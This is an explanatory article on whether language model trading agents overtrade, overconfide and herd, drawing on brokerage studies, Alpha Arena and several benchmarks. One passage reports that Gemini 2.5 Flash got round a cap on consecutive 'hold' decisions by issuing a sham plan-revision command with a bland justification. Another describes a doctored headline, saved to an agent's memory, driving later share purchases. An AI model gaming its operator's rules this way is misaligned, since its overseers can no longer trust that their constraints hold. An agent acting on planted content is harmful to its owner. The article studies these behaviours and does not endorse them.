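# Overtrading, Overconfidence and Herding in Language Model Trading Agents

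## Background: excess trading in human markets and how a language model trades

A language model trading agent is a program that gives market data to a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text, like the one behind ChatGPT), asks it what to buy or sell, and makes those trades. Such agents now trade cryptocurrency, company shares and contracts whose payouts depend on future events, and some trade with real money. Researchers who study them borrow much of their vocabulary from behavioural finance, which documents the mistakes human investors make. One of the field's best-known findings is that people trade too much. Judging how much is too much requires a standard, and the one in economic theory is surprisingly strict.

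### Why heavy trading needs an explanation

When a farmer sells grain to a baker, both gain, but when two traders speculate, each expects to profit at the other's expense. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) considers a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and could use it to speculate in grain futures. The paper proves that nobody would take the other side if all traders are fully rational and earlier trading has used up every swap that would benefit all parties. Since nobody still needs cash or insurance, the only remaining motive to trade is the hope of an advantageous bet, and another trader's willingness to accept the bet is evidence against it.

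In their example, two people, Ann and Bob, consider an even-money bet. Their chances of winning depend on which of five conditions holds, and each has only partial information about which it is. Condition 3 actually holds, which makes their chances exactly even. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows that it is 2 or 3. Given what each knows, each has two chances in three of winning, so naively both should bet.

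But Ann can think about what Bob would do under condition 4. He would know only that the condition was 4 or 5. Under condition 5 Ann would know the truth and refuse, so he would infer from her acceptance that it was 4, where she wins three times in four. He would therefore refuse. If Bob accepts, the condition must be 3, and Ann no longer has an advantage. Bob can reason the same way. The bet is then a coin toss, which anyone even slightly averse to risk will turn down.

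The result requires traders to agree on how to interpret new information. Starting with identical beliefs is enough to meet this condition, but it isn't necessary. It must also be common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. If some piece of news would then make everyone want to trade, they could have signed a contract in advance that took effect on that news. This contradicts the assumption that earlier trading had already used up the gains.

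Trading volume in real markets is high. Shares worth 76 per cent of the New York Stock Exchange's value changed hands in 1998, and daily currency trading at about that time equalled roughly a quarter of annual world trade and investment flows. Some of this trading has ordinary causes, such as a need for cash, taxes, or a wish to spread risk. Nobody knows how much trading those causes should produce, so volume alone is weak evidence that people trade too much. A better test is whether the trades earn enough to cover their costs.

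### What the brokerage records showed

In 1999 the economist Terrance Odean, in *Do Investors Trade Too Much?*, applied that test to 10,000 customer accounts at an American discount broker, using trades from 1987 to 1993. He chose a discount broker because its customers make their own decisions, without an adviser who might push trades to earn commissions. Selling one share and buying another cost them about 5.9 per cent, counting commissions and the bid-ask spread (the gap between the buying and selling prices), so a switch made for profit was worthwhile only if the new share beat the old one by nearly six percentage points. Over the next year the shares they bought returned 5.69 per cent on average and the shares they sold returned 9.00 per cent, so on average they would have done better to keep their old shares even if trading had been free.

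Odean then tried to rule out other explanations by looking only at customers who sold a whole holding at a profit and, within three weeks, bought shares in a company of similar or smaller size. These customers were unlikely to be selling to raise cash, claim a tax loss or reduce risk. The gap widened to 5.45 per cent against 11.27 per cent.

This is worse than the simplest account of overconfidence predicts. An investor who trusts worthless information is in effect picking at random and should lose only the trading costs. Investors who buy shares that do worse than the ones they sold must be misreading information that has some predictive value. Odean thought many of them were probably misreading the same information, and suggested it might be recent price history because nearly everyone can see it.

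Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, measured the cost of this activity in a larger set of accounts, those of 66,465 households from 1991 to 1996. The average household turned over about 75 per cent of its shares a year, where turnover is the value traded divided by the value of the portfolio, counting a sale and the purchase that replaces it once. It earned 18.7 per cent annually before costs, slightly more than the market's 17.9, but 16.4 after costs. The households that traded most earned 11.4 per cent after costs, against 18.5 for those that traded little, although the two groups' returns before costs hardly differed.

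Trading costs were the right size to explain the gap in returns, which was about 7 percentage points. The households that traded most turned over more than 250 per cent of their portfolios a year. A round trip (a purchase and the later sale) cost about 4 per cent on average, or about 2.4 per cent when weighted by trade size. At those rates, two and a half round trips a year cost between 6 and 10 per cent of a portfolio. This is overtrading in the strict sense, meaning that the households traded more than their information justified and the extra trades lowered their returns.

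Whether overconfidence causes excess trading is harder to establish. Barber and Odean (2001), in *Boys will be Boys*, compared men with women because psychologists had found men to be more overconfident in areas such as finance. Across more than 35,000 households, men traded 45 per cent more than women. Barber and Odean estimated that trading reduced men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. But men and women may also differ in other traits that lead to trading, such as a taste for thrills. Cueva, Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues (2019), in *Boys will still be boys*, tested the role of overconfidence directly in an experiment and found that differences in confidence explained none of the gap in trading between men and women. Risk aversion, financial literacy and competitiveness also seemed unlikely to explain it.

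### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence" in earlier research. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who answered three quiz questions correctly thinks he answered five. Overplacement is thinking you rank higher than you do, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that your beliefs are accurate. When psychologists ask people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true answer less than half the time.

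These kinds of overconfidence do not increase and decrease together. After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. After an easy quiz, the pattern reverses. Evidence that people are overconfident in one way is therefore poor evidence that they are overconfident in another.

Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that theory links to trading volume. In models that Odean and Alexandros Benos each published in 1998, investors overestimate how precise their information is. An investor who treats a rumour as near-proof gives little weight to the fact that a well-informed stranger is willing to sell, so the reasoning that stopped Ann and Bob no longer prevents the trade. In these models, investors with stronger overprecision trade more and can expect to be worse off.

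Measurements of real people fit this less neatly. People who overrate their own investing skill, or the reliability of a particular market signal, trade more, but those who give overly narrow ranges on general questions do not reliably do so. Moore and Healy also point out that a person who is too sure of their answer to a single yes-or-no question is both overestimating and being overprecise, and no analysis of the answer can separate the two. A contract on whether an event will happen poses this kind of question. Where the distinction makes no difference, "overconfidence" here means confidence higher than accuracy warrants.

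### Calibration, the disposition effect and herding

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled, for example by giving the long-run average chance of rain every morning, which doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be dry.

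The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning positions too early and keep losing ones too long. Barber and Odean (1999), in *The Courage of Misguided Convictions*, trace the name to Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman, who in 1985 explained the effect by a desire to avoid regret. For example, an investor who needs money for a car might own two shares, one worth more than she paid and one worth less. She sells the one that has gone up because selling the other would mean admitting a mistake, even though what she paid has no bearing on how either share will do next.

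Herding means setting aside one's own information to copy earlier traders. A tourist herds when he skips the empty restaurant his guidebook recommends and joins the crowd next door, which may be sensible. In an information cascade, people make the same decision one after another regardless of their private information. Suppose two employers reject a job applicant. A third interviews her and likes her, but rejects her because the first two did. A fourth sees three rejections and treats them as stronger evidence than two, although the third revealed nothing new about her.

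Traders can also act alike without copying one another. Sushil Bikhchandani and Sunil Sharma, in their review of herd behaviour in financial markets, use the term "spurious herding" for traders who independently make the same decision because they face the same circumstances and hold the same information. A shared flaw has a similar effect. Pupils who learned from a textbook with a misprint will give the same wrong answer even in separate rooms. One way to tell imitation from a common cause is to hide everyone else's choices, since only imitation would then stop. For the same reason, keeping traders from seeing one another's orders might prevent imitation but would not correct a shared flaw.

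### How a trading agent works

All of these terms describe behaviour, so researchers can look for them in a program's trades without deciding whether a program can feel regret. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, describe the usual design as a loop. One turn of it runs roughly like this:

1. A timer or a market event starts the cycle. Software collects recent prices, news and the state of the account, including cash, open positions and the gain or loss on each.
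2. The software puts this into a prompt, the text that the model receives, along with standing instructions (the goal, the permitted assets, the limits on risk) and any notes saved from earlier cycles.
3. The model writes some reasoning and then a decision in a fixed format, such as an order to buy ten shares, sometimes with a stated probability.
4. Ordinary code reads the decision, checks it against the available cash and the risk limits, and sends the order to an exchange or a simulated market.
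5. The software records the result, which goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

In the simplest version, the model keeps nothing from one cycle to the next except what the software gives back to it, such as saved notes. These notes can strongly affect later trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a doctored headline reports an upgrade for the chip maker Nvidia. The agent saves a note that the outlook is positive and relies on it to buy 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that.

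Older trading algorithms follow written rules, and a given version always responds the same way to the same inputs, but a language model agent may not. Ren and colleagues add that the agent's written reasons for an order can differ from what actually drove it, and that the vendor can update the model without the agent's owner changing anything. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how an agent usually trades.

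### Where a bias could enter

A language model's trading habits may come from its training data, which includes both enthusiastic posts from investors' forums and textbook warnings against overtrading. It is not clear in advance which would have more influence. The training data can also reveal the outcomes an agent is tested on, since an agent tested on last year's prices may use a model trained on last year's news. Ren and colleagues cite a study, *Profit Mirage*, in which the risk-adjusted returns of trading agents fell by 51 to 62 per cent after the training data ended.

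Developers then tune the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, and in some cases to earn trading profits. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this tuning could produce overconfidence. A prompt that describes a bold trader or demands a trade every time might also produce it. Tools, meaning the data feeds and programs available to the model, determine what it has to work with. If a feed contains only the last hour of prices, the model is likely to base its forecast on that hour. The schedule sets how often the agent can trade. An agent that runs every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day, so one needless trade per hundred decisions adds up to nearly five a day.

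Only 47 of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely included explicit trading costs. If a test leaves out these costs, its results will not show the lower net returns that Barber and Odean found among households that traded often.

It matters which of these is responsible, because a bad schedule affects one agent and its owner can change the timer, while a flaw in the base model (the language model that an agent runs on, as distinct from its prompt, tools and settings) could affect every agent built on it. We therefore need to know whether agents share people's biases, such as trading too often, trusting their own forecasts too much, selling winners early and following the crowd, and whether they fail together. When thousands of investors make separate mistakes, many of those mistakes cancel out in the market price. Mistakes that come from a shared base model may not cancel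 out, even if no agent sees what the others are doing.

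## How often the agents trade and what the trading costs

To find overtrading, we have to separate what the trading itself cost from the account's other gains and losses. An agent can lose money without trading too much, for example by making a few sensible bets that go wrong or by holding shares while the market falls.

### Telling overtrading from bad luck

High turnover alone is weak evidence of overtrading, since a trader with good information should trade on it often. The difference between returns before and after costs is what the trading cost, and the return before costs shows whether there was any profit to cover it. Odean's comparison of the shares a trader bought with the shares she sold can also identify trades that would have lost money even if trading had been free.

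These comparisons need hundreds of trades, because luck can outweigh any real difference over a handful. A trader can calculate her costs before she starts, so comparing costs doesn't require that many trades.

Suppose an exchange charges 5.5 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) on each purchase and each sale, or 11 for a round trip. A trader uses 5 times leverage, so she borrows enough to hold a $500 position for every $100 of her own. The fee applies to the whole $500, so a round trip costs her 55 cents, or 0.55 per cent of her $100. If she stakes her whole account each time and has no edge, her wins and losses roughly cancel and each round trip multiplies the account by 0.9945. After 170 round trips, she has about 39 per cent of it left (0.9945^170). Without leverage, she would still have 83 per cent. An agent that runs every three minutes could make 170 round trips in 17 hours.

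The same fee determines how often she has to be right. Say every trade ends when the price has moved 50 basis points, either for her or against her. After the fee a win brings in 39 and a loss costs 61, so she breaks even only if she wins 61 per cent of the time. In general, for a price move *g* and a round-trip cost *c*, the break-even win rate is

p = 1/2 + c / (2g).

Leverage drops out of this formula because it multiplies gains, losses and fees equally. A trader who accepts moves of 20 basis points has to be right 77.5 per cent of the time, while one who waits for moves of 200 basis points has to be right only about 53 per cent of the time.

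### Six models with real money

Small gains and high fees were the problem in Alpha Arena, the best-known public test of these agents. The contest is run by Nof1, an AI company whose main business is software for building trading agents. In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price, never expire, and let traders use leverage or bet on a fall in the price. Every model received the same prompt and only numerical data, with no news. Every two or three minutes, each model could open a position in one of six coins, close one, or hold.

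Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that in trial runs before launch, the agents over-traded and took quick, tiny gains that fees then erased. Trading costs dominated the results. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require a plan for leaving each trade, encourage fewer and larger positions, allow leverage, and tie position size to the model's stated confidence. The exit plans and larger targets could have solved the fee problem, but leverage alone could not, since fees grow with the position. The public season therefore tested agents whose worst overtrading Nof1 had already tried to correct.

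One trade from that season shows why targets matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about $10,300 in its account, bought 0.62 of a bitcoin at $108,026 and planned to sell at $111,000. It kept to the plan through 443 consecutive checks over nearly 16 hours, until the price reached the target, for a profit of about $1,840. At the fee in the example above, buying and selling would have cost about $75, a small fraction of the profit. If Claude had sold after a 0.1% rise, it would have gained $67, less than the fees.

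The models still traded at very different rates. Over the season Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and Claude made 38. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared final balances that ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) published:

| Model | Final balance, from $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
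| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

ForkLog adds that the contest's own website showed even worse results, so the amounts are approximate.

The number of trades does not explain this order. Claude traded about a sixth as often as Gemini and finished only $354 ahead of it. Grok had typically been the least active model in the trial runs, and it lost more than either. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* reports that by 23 October Gemini had made 105 trades, paid $908 in fees and fallen to $3,832. The fees were high for less than a week of trading, but they made up only about 15 per cent of its loss, and the rest came from bets that lost money before costs. Gemini then made another 133 trades and finished with more money than it had on 23 October, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra trade does harm.

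Each model also had to state its confidence in every trade. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Nof1 wrote during the season that confidence seemed "decoupled from actual trading performance". Qwen went on to finish first and GPT-5 last, but with six models and a single run, that could easily be a coincidence.

Later results give more reason to think so. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported that Season 1.5 began in November 2025 with $320,000. The season ended on 3 December. Aigazine ranked a new model, Grok 4.20, first with a return of 12.11 per cent, while most others lost money. Shortly after the season closed, Qwen3 Max, the previous winner, was down to $5,953. In May 2026 Nof1 was still preparing a second full season, in which models could search the web and take several steps before each decision. Azhang told ThinkAdvisor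 (2026) that handing a language model money and letting it run was "not a thing yet".

### Whether the trades lose money before costs

Alpha Arena has too few trades to show whether they were bad or merely expensive, but simulated trading in past markets produces thousands. The closest thing to Odean's test on language models is in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), which ran six models in three periods of the American share market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the long fall of 2022 and the rally of 2026. The agents could hold shares in up to 10 of 56 large companies and made a decision after every fifth trading day. In 91 runs they made 9,101 purchases and sales.

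Wang compared each share with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Over the next five trading days, the shares the agents bought beat SPY by 0.18 percentage points on average, and the shares they sold beat it by 0.32. Over twenty days, the figures were 1.01 for purchases and 0.94 for sales. Both groups beat the index because the list consists of companies that are large today and leaves out those that shrank. The gap between purchases and sales is tiny and reverses between five and twenty days, so it is probably noise. Selling one share and buying another cost at least 0.10 percentage points, more than the 0.07 points by which purchases beat sales over twenty days.

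By this measure the agents paid to swap some shares for others that did about as well. That is overtrading, but milder than that of Odean's customers, whose new shares trailed their old ones by more than three percentage points over a year. The comparison is inexact because Odean checked his result on customers who sold one holding and soon bought another, whereas many of the agents' sales moved money into cash. Wang's second check avoids this problem by replacing the share in each decision with a random one from the same industry on the same day. The agents' decisions landed on average at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill.

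The ten models in *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) differed much more from one another. They traded shares in 300 large Chinese companies every day from January 2024 to April 2026. The experimenters hid the companies' names and the dates so that the models could not rely on what they remembered. They also split each return into a part due to the market as a whole, a part due to general styles (such as favouring shares that have recently risen), and a remainder due to the choice of particular shares. The table gives that remainder beside the turnover. Turnover counts purchases and sales separately, so replacing a whole portfolio once adds 2. The estimate of yearly costs uses the simulator's charges of 5 basis points to buy and 15 to sell.

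| Model | Turnover per year | Approximate yearly trading costs (% of portfolio) | Total return (%) | Return from choosing shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 101 | 10 | +8 | −39 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 10 | −4 | −62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85 | 9 | −24 | −78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73 | 7 | +1 | −43 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 44 | 4 | +56 | −7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 32 | 3 | +85 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 3 | +59 | 0 |
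| Step 3.5 Flash | 25 | 2 | +22 | −14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 1 | +61 | −15 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 14 | 1 | +61 | −5 |

All ten agents traded heavily by human standards. Even Doubao replaced its portfolio about seven times a year, almost three times the rate that defined the most active American households in the 1990s. It could afford to because a round trip cost 0.2 per cent in the simulator, compared with about 4 per cent for those households.

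The four models with the highest turnover also made the worst choices of shares. The formula for the last column uses only holdings and share prices, so these models lost on their choices even before trading costs. The four resemble Odean's customers more than Wang's agents do. Among the other six models, higher turnover doesn't go with worse choices, and GPT-5.5, which traded only slightly more than Doubao, made the worst choices of the six.

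Heavy trading did not necessarily cause the poor choices, since a model that reads the data badly might both change its mind often and choose badly. The same study ran eighteen conventional forecasting programs, trained on Chinese share prices, through the same simulator. XGBoost had a turnover of 102 and returned 66 per cent, whereas ALSTM had a turnover of 95 and returned 23 per cent. Turnover alone does not show whether an agent trades too much. A turnover of 100 is too much for Gemini because its information did not justify that much trading.

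This is why studies that leave out trading costs are of little use for judging overtrading. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had thirteen models trade shares in 20 large American companies for 82 days in 2025. Buying all 20 and holding them returned 0.4 per cent. Eight of the models beat that, most of them by about two percentage points, although according to the abstract most models struggle to outperform this strategy. The simulation charged nothing for trading, and the paper reports returns and risk but not turnover. At the charges in the Chinese study, an agent that traded like Gemini 3.1 Pro would have paid more than 3 per cent over those 82 days and lost its entire lead, while one that traded like Doubao would have paid about 0.5 per cent.

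### What sets the rate of trading

An agent's owner can fix overtrading by rewriting its instructions if those determine how often it trades, but may have to change models if the base model determines it. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. Eight models managed the same portfolios over 2025 prices under two instructions. One was to protect the shares against a fall by buying options, and the other was to earn income by selling options.

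Each model completed between 233 and 807 option trades when told to protect the portfolio, and between 164 and 852 when told to earn income. GPT-OSS-120B made the most trades under both instructions. Changing the instruction typically changed a model's count by a factor of about 1.7, so the choice of model usually mattered more. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, with 588 trades when told to protect the portfolio and 164 when told to earn income.

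In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues removed parts of the prompt given to three models trading options that expired the same day. With the full prompt, the models averaged 29.5 trades a session. Removing information affected trading much more than removing the task's rules, which left the average at 30.7. Without the measures of how sensitive each option's price was to other changes, and without some of the price history, the average fell to 4.4. Without information about their own holdings, the models averaged 16.1 trades, and their worst losses from a peak rose from 4.4 to 12.4 per cent.

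Other instructions have had large effects. Nof1 rewrote its prompt to curb overtrading. In Wang's experiments, telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 per cent of the account in cash when the market looked uncertain cut the share of its money in stocks by 30 percentage points, and did so in all six comparisons. A rule that gives a number is easy for a model to follow, but the general rules of a trading task may add little to what it would do anyway, which would explain why deleting them changed so little.

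How much an agent trades can also depend on whether it sees real company names, and the effect differs between models. Zhu and colleagues tested three models with real names and dates, then with both hidden. Claude Opus 4.7's turnover rose from 21 to 74 when they were hidden, while GPT-5.5's rose from 27 to 30 and Doubao's from 31 to 34. The effect also varied by model in the run-by-run records from Wang's study. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 71 purchases and sales per run with real names and 161 without, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's average rose from 93 to 123. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 264 to 221.

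The written reasons in the Chinese study suggest why seeing a company's name might slow trading. With names visible, Step 3.5 Flash, the model that Zhu and colleagues examined most closely, described a company as a "defensive blue-chip" or the leader of the liquor industry. With names hidden, it cited the share's rank by recent return. That rank can change every day, while a company's reputation lasts for years, so an agent that follows the ranking will keep getting new reasons to trade. This explanation is only a guess, because the written reasons may not reflect what drove the decisions.

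### Agents that trade too little

Trading too little is just as common in these studies as overtrading, and easier to miss because it produces no fees. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model in Wang's study, sometimes made only one purchase in a year. Claude Haiku 5.5 made only four decisions in 2022 and gained 1.4 per cent while SPY lost 18.6 per cent, so its inactivity looked wise. In the 2026 rally it was again among the least active models, and it gained 2.4 per cent while SPY gained 12.1 per cent.

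Most of the agents in that study kept a lot of cash. With names hidden, they had on average 57 per cent of their money in shares in 2026, 44 per cent in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2020. They also timed their trades badly, with 69 per cent in shares at the market's peak in February 2020 and 14 per cent at the bottom in March. At the end of June, after most of the recovery, they still had only 42 per cent in shares. The agents sold quickly and bought back slowly, so a burst of trading was followed by too little. A simple rule that buys shares in a rising trend, without a language model, earned 67 per cent that year, while the best average for any of the models was 25 per cent.

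An inactive agent may be careful or may be missing opportunities, depending on whether it had any information to trade on. In one test, Zhu and colleagues gave Step 3.5 Flash a list of shares without prices or any other data. When codes replaced the company names, the model kept all its money in cash, which was the right answer. With real names, it traded solely on what it associated with the companies and lost 0.16 per cent, even though the prompt had said it could do nothing.

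Agents that are free not to trade often trade anyway. In the study of options, all eight models traded in each of the 102 same-day sessions, although each lost money in the median session. When agents bet on companies' earnings announcements in another task, Gemini 3 Flash stayed out of 10 per cent of cases and Qwen3 235B nearly 10 per cent, while three other models never stayed out. The most extreme abstention came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had never skipped a same-day session but made no trade in 96 per cent of them when the sensitivity measures and part of the price history were missing.

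A rule that forces an agent to act can also backfire. In one trial version of Alpha Arena, Nof1 allowed at most three "hold" decisions in a row. The test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote in its reasoning that it could not hold a fourth time. It then issued a command to revise its trading plan, gave a bland justification, and went back to holding. Without this workaround, it would have placed a trade it would not otherwise have made, and anyone looking only at the trade record would have taken it for an overtrader.

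### Memory, chance and the price of a trade

Some models have memorised how past markets moved, which can distort a simulation. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over various 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking, against 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 could correctly describe how Apple's shares moved in 2021 without running a search. An agent that has memorised such moves could trade often and profitably, and so appear to have information that justified its turnover.

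Testing only on dates after the training data ends avoids this, but leaves a short test period that shrinks with each new model. The alternative is to hide names and dates, which seems to work. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the disguised shares, none named the right company at the first attempt more than 3 per cent of the time. But the disguise also changes how agents trade, as Claude Opus 4.7's jump in turnover shows, so the test measures slightly different behaviour from that of the agent a customer would run. The problem that hiding names guards against may also be smaller than it seems, since GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for shares were no better when it saw the real names.

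Many simulations also leak future information by matching news to prices by date, so an agent that trades at the four o'clock close sees headlines from that evening. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company results and bets on a fall after bad ones. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade. When each headline appeared only at its real time of publication and the trade went through at the next morning's opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points. A study that matches news by date would therefore make frequent trading on news look like skill.

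Mistakes in the prompt can distort results in the other direction. Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them as oldest to newest even though the prompt explained the order. An agent that mistakes a falling price for a rising one will trade badly, partly because of how the prompt presented the data.

Many rankings understate the effect of chance. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Rankings also depend on the market's direction. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B ranked last in the falling market of early 2025 and first in the rising market that followed. Alpha Arena ran each model once, for 17 days, with leverage, so its final standings are very weak evidence of which model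 trades best. The trial runs are better evidence on trading frequency, because Nof1 saw the same differences between models across runs.

Alpha Arena did have real prices. A simulation has to assume the price at which each order goes through, and for frequent traders that assumption can determine the result. Luo and colleagues at first charged a nominal hundredth of a cent for the gap between the quoted price and the price the agent got, and three of the eight models made a small average profit on same-day options. When the simulator used the real market's typical gap of half a cent, all three profits disappeared, the average loss across the eight models rose from 0.22 to 0.45 per cent a session, and the models' ranking changed.

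## Whether the agents' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A contract on a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price is roughly the market's estimate of the event's probability. An agent that puts the chance at 75 per cent will want to buy at 65 cents. If the events it rates at 75 per cent happen only 65 per cent of the time, its overconfidence leads it to overtrade, paying fees on trades that have no expected gain.

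### Two ways to score a forecast

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group forecasts with similar probabilities, such as everything between 80 and 90 per cent, and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − f_b|

Here N is the number of forecasts, n_b is the number in group b, p_b is their average probability, and f_b is the share of the events they forecast that happened. An ECE of 0.10 means the forecasts were off by ten percentage points on average. It doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

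The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability p_i and the outcome o_i, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose an agent gives five events a 90 per cent chance and five others a 60 per cent chance, and three events in each group happen. The 60 per cent forecasts match the outcomes and the 90 per cent forecasts are 30 points too high, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. The Brier score is 0.285. A forecaster who knew nothing about any particular event and gave all ten the base rate (how often such events happen overall) of 60 per cent would do better on both measures, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24.

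### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can give a confidence figure for every action with little extra computation, but that the wording of the prompt affects how well calibrated the figure is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80 and 100 per cent, usually in multiples of five. A model that rarely goes below 80 per cent cannot be well calibrated on questions it gets right only about half the time.

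Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, so that seven "yes" answers out of ten count as 70 per cent confidence in "yes". For an agent, this can mean repeating a whole series of searches and decisions, which takes a lot of computation. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also look certain. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can instead read the probability it gave to each word of its answer. Researchers can also have the model bet on its answer and treat the size of the stake as its confidence.

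A model's stated confidence may have little to do with what it does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models decline to answer and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models' decisions hardly changed as the penalty rose, whereas a cautious person would have declined more often. This fits Nof1's remark that confidence in Alpha Arena seemed unrelated to trading results.

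### Overconfidence on Kalshi questions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, too late for the answers to be in the models' training data. The models received each question and its rules, but no prices or news. The prompt asked them to answer yes or no, then give the probability of "yes", and told them to be calibrated.

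The reported expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, but much of that difference probably comes from the scoring. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but put the probability of "yes" below 50 per cent only once. It was apparently giving its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If it correctly answered "no" with 95 per cent confidence, the scoring counted this as a 95 per cent forecast of something that didn't happen. Claude answered "no" 191 times and put the probability of "yes" below 50 per cent 177 times, so the problem barely affects its score. The other three models fell between these extremes.

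Comparing each model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer was right avoids most of this problem:

| Model | Reported ECE | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Wrong when over 90% confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 14.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.298 | 79.4 | 67.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1 | 65.3 | 27.7 |
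| Qwen3 235B | 0.297 | 81.7 | 65.7 | 32.4 |

All five models were overconfident, by between 4.5 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points, slightly less than Qwen3. Forecasts made with more than 90 per cent confidence should be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time, but the models' were wrong between 15 and 32 per cent of the time. Claude's forecasts were too extreme in both directions. Events it gave about a 5 per cent chance happened 19 per cent of the time, and events it gave about a 95 per cent chance happened 70 per cent of the time, although these groups contained only 36 and 20 questions respectively.

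### Underconfidence at the World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, found that all four agents they tested were underconfident. The outcome each agent thought most likely happened more often than the agent had predicted. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, the agents searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of play money at real bookmakers' odds.

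The agents chose the same most likely outcome in 92 per cent of matches, but they bet very differently:

| Agent | Correct picks (%) | ECE | Total staked | Profit | Return (%) | Bets against the favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4 | 0.116 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1 | 58 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3 | 0.111 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4 | 0.068 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7 | 14 |
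| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3 | 0.097 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3 | 5 |

Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, more than any of the agents made. But it would have meant staking $10,400, so the return would have been about 10 per cent, almost the same as Grok's.

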